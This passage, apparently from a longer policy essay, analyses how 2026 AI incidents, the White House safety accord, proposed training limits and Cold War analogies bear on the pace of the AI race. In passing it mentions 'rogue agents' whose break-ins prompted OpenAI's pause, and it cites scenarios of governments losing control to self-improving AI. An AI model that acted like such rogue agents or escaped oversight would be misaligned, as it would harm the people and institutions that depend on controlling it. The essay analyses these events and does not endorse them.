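OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes it as voluntary, and it creates no legal rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The text mentions future laws only vaguely, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according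 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord was clearly a response to the break-ins, and Trump probably would not have called the companies together that month without them. It was also a way to avoid doing more. A few days earlier he had agreed with Xi Jinping that their governments would share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that he also backed more data centres on the day of the signing. His AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the accord as already a success, while Amodei called it only "a start".

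Members of Congress had threatened to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders was promising Senate action by mid-August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. The existing binding rules were older than the shock. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the speed of AI progress and the use of AI to improve itself. He also welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting incidents. His company had begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily, but it could stop at any time.

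On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Developers would not cross a limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points to a practical flaw in such limits. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and each company divides words differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total prediction error of 105 units. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has an average error of about 0.81 per token, while one that splits it into 150 has an average of 0.70. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the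 error per letter would remove this particular problem.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea. They wrote that no company should pass a capability threshold until it could show adequate safeguards, and that the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

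The idea behind the proposal predates the break-ins. In a 2023 essay covered by The Decoder, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted special rules for systems above a high capability threshold, and suggested that developers might agree to limit yearly progress. OpenAI had also repeated before the break-ins that powerful systems must stay "subject to human control". The break-ins probably explain why the company returned to the idea in 2026 and made it more specific.

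Investors kept putting money into the companies throughout. Basu reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, even as it warned prospective investors that its technology might pose existential risks. These figures are what the companies hoped for, and some of their spending plans may have changed without public notice, but nothing here resembles a lasting cut in spending.

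The break-ins were a cause of OpenAI's September pause and the White House accord. They seem to have sped up Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals more than caused them. So far, their effect on the overall pace of AI development has been a delay of weeks at two companies.

Less than five months had passed since the first disclosure, too little time to tell whether legislation would follow. Five months after Truman announced the Soviet bomb, his administration was still lowering the limit on military spending, and five months after Sputnik, Eisenhower had not yet asked Congress to create NASA.

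## Claims that one AI event could change the race

People who expect one event to change the AI race disagree about how. Some expect companies to build faster, or to build more than planned. Others expect a government to take charge, or an accident to slow everyone down. In the nuclear cases, a technical surprise by itself mostly changed when a buildup happened, and the largest increase in the size of a buildup came with a war. But AI capacity is growing much faster than missile forces did, so a change in timing could matter more.

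### A new Sputnik

Siskind (2026) writes in *China's Sputnik moment* that today's equivalent of Sputnik is "an AI model trained in China". The article is about how President Trump can win the AI race, so the comparison is a call to compete harder. Chinese writers have had similar worries about American models. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Li (2026), an official at a Chinese state think tank, warns in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that such breakthroughs might intensify geopolitical competition.

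In its commentary on DeepSeek, RUSI reserves the term "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI surpassing American AI, and describes two ways this could happen. China might put cheap models to better use throughout its economy, which would not be a shock because Americans would notice it only slowly. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, which would be a shock.

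CSIS defines the term almost the opposite way, reserving it for cases where the United States is ahead but hides it, or where the public is likely to overreact and so make useful programmes possible. This definition fits 1957 better, because Eisenhower doubled the planned number of intermediate-range missiles largely to reassure the public, though he still thought the bomber was the better weapon.

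Whether another scare would produce more AI depends on who limits the spending. In 1950 Truman's budget ceiling kept officials from getting the forces they wanted, until the Korean War removed it. Companies now supply most of the money for AI, and DeepSeek's R1 had no visible effect on their spending forecasts. A Chinese breakthrough would be more likely to raise the spending that Congress controls, such as funding for military AI and university research.

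Some writers suspect that such moments are largely pretexts. After China tested an orbital weapon in 2021, an American military official called it "very close to a Sputnik moment". The Ploughshares Monitor's *The Sputnik moment re-examined* (2021) replied that American defences could not stop China's existing missiles either, so the test had not changed the balance of power. It called the original Sputnik moment "at least partly manufactured" by military interests. That fairly describes the Air Force, which used the Gaither report to ask for 600 missiles, but not Eisenhower, who tried to calm people down.

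### Events that bring in the state

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that several "Mythos moments" convince Washington that it is losing control. Its analysts warn that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint rules that let each country inspect the other's data centres.

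The project calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also see a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires.

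The scenario is realistic in requiring more than one event, since the Soviet test alone had not persuaded Truman to pay for NSC-68. But unlike the test, which had shown what the Soviets could build, the invasion of South Korea changed what Truman thought they might do.

A series of similar AI incidents might have less effect each time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) calls this "frog boiling" and gives the example of police drones. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and 2024, which caused outrage in the region but no lasting response.

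A single event can more easily prompt the state to intervene if the state only has to give or refuse permission. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Mythos drove the White House to create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for the most advanced models. Officials could do this without new funding from Congress. ChinaTalk expects a Chinese company to match Mythos soon and wonders whether Beijing will panic too.

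A government that wanted to build AI itself would need far more. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, imagines an American "sprint" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can. The sprint would cost 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, the peak share of both the wartime atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon programme. Belfield put this at about $84 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly three times as much on buildings and equipment in 2024. A government project on the scale Belfield describes would therefore change who controlled the technology more than it changed total spending on it.

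### Incidents that bring restraint

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an event that does limited harm but reveals a much greater danger. *Warning shots* (2026) reports that many people expect governments to do nothing until AI causes something like Chernobyl, and that some even hope for it. It argues that no disaster is needed, because job losses, smaller incidents and public campaigns could also persuade politicians, who would realise that their own lives were at risk. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

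*Warning shots* points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and that the United States and the Soviet Union later said they wanted disarmament. This precedent is discouraging because both countries built the bomb despite understanding its power, and their talks on international control had failed by early 1947.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic about incidents. It lists eight conditions for an incident to bring effective restraint. The incident must be likely to happen, come early enough for people to react, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must then blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

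Many incidents would fail to change the race because nobody could prove that AI was responsible. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that an AI had helped someone design a virus. Other incidents would increase the demand for AI. After a large cyberattack, companies would want AI for defence. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, and people who see robots destroyed instead of soldiers killed may want more robots.

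*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts that warning shots will usually result in "a confused mess". *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful and argues that preparation is worthwhile because the response could go well or badly.

The nuclear cases mostly support these writers' pessimism about waiting, although that pessimism also suits their argument for acting now. Within weeks of the announcement of the 1949 Soviet test, six government advisers proposed renouncing the hydrogen bomb, but Truman decided to go ahead with it.

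Sputnik did lead to some restraint. Lehman writes that fear of Soviet missiles increased the pressure for the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, and that worry about weapons in space eventually led to the Outer Space Treaty. But the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, and neither measure limited the number of missiles.

The Cuban missile crisis led the American and Soviet governments to set up a hotline and agree to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, though they had been negotiating the ban since 1958. The crisis also strengthened the Soviet case for building more missiles.

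*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that some rules now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no working criteria exist for when one government should involve others. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy paper recommends "break-glass plans" for crises. Alexander makes a similar case for *AI 2040*, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. NSC-68 was such a plan, already in circulation when North Korea attacked.

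### Races that may not exist

Belfield worries that an event, or a rumour, will convince well-meaning experts that they are in a race when they are not. Scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942. In the late 1950s the analyst Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked up to seventy hours a week to prevent a surprise attack by Soviet missiles, most of which did not exist. Belfield also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets only ever made 93 of their new jet bomber, the M-4.

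Belfield thinks the first mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and the second brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That second estimate is too high for Atlas, which Sputnik hardly sped up, and even Polaris arrived only two or three years sooner.

When Belfield's argument appeared, one reader objected that it relied on hindsight, because the scientists could not have known what Hitler would do. Belfield agreed that they were "arguably right, ex ante" to start. Another reader pointed out that governments also underestimate their rivals, as the CIA did when it predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come years later than it did. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not claim that imaginary races were the more common error.

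Better information may not stop a race once it has begun. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning, in 1944, that there was no German programme to deter. Kennedy asked for more missiles four months after his analysts concluded that the Soviets had very few.

The United States has a real rival in AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the best Chinese models only two or three months behind the best American ones, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. But the two countries may be pursuing different goals. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on widespread use of AI, especially in industry.

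Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States stay ahead and warns that the time to secure its lead is limited. Asia Society doubts that the race has a finish line and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

The idea of a race also helps people get things they want for other reasons. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, therefore advise officials to examine claims of a race dispassionately before paying for a buildup.

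### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

A company can raise its spending plans within weeks, while the armed forces in the Cold War had to wait for the president and Congress. Investors can also pull out quickly, so a financial scare could slow AI development even if nobody had become more worried about safety.

The AI race also has more than two rivals. American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, and an accident at one company may slow only that company. In Richardson's equations, two rivals with the values used earlier eventually reach stable arms levels, but three rivals who each react just as strongly to both of the others never do, because 0.3 + 0.3 is more than 0.5.

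*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games about the future of AI, run over four years. It found that races were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of countries. Games are weak evidence of what real executives would do, but aligning those interests was hardly a problem with missiles, because the government was the only customer. On the other hand, only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and Alexander argues that this would make an agreement between Washington and Beijing easier to enforce.

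The largest difference between AI and nuclear missiles is that AI can help build its own successors. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, automating AI research causes an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps speeding itself up. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

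An event that led a company to automate its research a few months earlier could therefore have much larger effects than one that sped up a missile program. Kokotajlo wants governments to prohibit these rapid intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### What six months would be worth

Suppose a company's computing capacity doubles every six months, and an alarming event leads it to carry out its whole plan six months early. For as long as the growth lasts, it then has twice the capacity it would otherwise have had. If capacity grew by 5 per cent a year, the same change would give it only about 2.5 per cent more, because the square root of 1.05 is about 1.025. Both original plans start at 100 units in the table.

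| Years later | Doubling every six months | Same plan, six months early | Growing 5 per cent a year | Same plan, six months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100.0 | 102.5 |
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 105.0 | 107.6 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 110.3 | 113.0 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 115.8 | 118.6 |

Missile programmes also had planned totals. In early 1958 the Air Force planned to have 130 ICBMs, and once it had them all, it no longer mattered much how soon the first ones had arrived. AI companies have no such total, so an event that changes only the timing of their buildup can look for years as if it had changed the size.

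If the event moves every company ahead by six months, none of them gains on the others, but everyone else has six months less to prepare. In the two years it might take to pass a new law, capacity would grow by about 10 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent a year, but sixteenfold if it doubled every six months.

Delays become more damaging for the same reason. A company that stopped growing for one month would have about 11 per cent less capacity at every later date. OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 probably reduced its capacity by less than that, because the company stopped training models but kept building data centres.

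Growth may be slower than in the example. The four large companies' capital spending rose by about half in 2024, and at that rate a six-month lead would mean about 24 per cent more capacity. Growth may also speed up, and if AI-driven research cut the doubling time to three months, the same lead would mean four times the capacity.

Companies may not be able to bring the whole plan forward. If chip factories are running at full capacity, as the American bomb plants were in 1950, one company can get its chips early only by taking them from another. Companies might also order early and then order less later, which would shrink the gain.

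Doubling computing capacity does not make an AI model twice as good, and rivals can copy the resulting models. Soviet scientists used stolen designs for their first atomic bomb, and Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in AI models despite American limits on the chips they can buy.

Cost, a shortage of electricity or a legal limit will also stop growth at some point. If it stopped at 6,400 units, the original plan would reach that level after three years and the faster plan after two and a half. The advantage would disappear once the original plan caught up, but for most of those three years the company would have had twice the capacity.
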